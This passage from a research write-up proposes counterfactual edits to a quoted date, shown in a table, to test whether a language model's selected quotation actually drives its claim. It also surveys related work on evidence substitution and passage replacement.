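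In the bridge example, the software would let the model select "The Corvale Bridge opened in 1931", change the date to 1947 in the selected text, and let the model continue. Changing the passages separately would narrow down the source:

| Date in the quotation | Date in the passages | If the model still writes 1931, the date came from |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 1931 | The passages or memory |
| 1931 | 1947 | The quotation or memory |
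| 1947 | 1947 | Memory |

If the model writes 1947 in the first case, the quotation influenced the claim, at least when the model's sources conflict.

Neither Slobodkin and colleagues nor Yeginbergen and colleagues ran a test like this, but related work describes most of the methods it would need. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a method that replaces one step of an agent's reasoning with a contradictory one and reruns the agent from that point. The same method would work on a quotation. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) separates the evidence a model is given while reasoning from the evidence it is given while answering. One of its controls replaces the written reasoning with a summary extracted from the correct evidence, which is close to giving the model a quotation it did not select.

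Jain and Vedam changed whole passages instead. Replacing an important passage lowered accuracy by 31.5 percentage points, about as much as removing it, while duplicating it made no difference. These results show that the passages mattered, but a model can rely on a passage and still ignore the sentence it selected from that passage.

If the model could see only the quotation when it writes the claim, the first row of the table would be a clean test, because the model could produce the original date only from memory. But the model would also lose the surrounding context. If the quotation left out a necessary detail, the answer would be incomplete or the model might fill the gap from memory.
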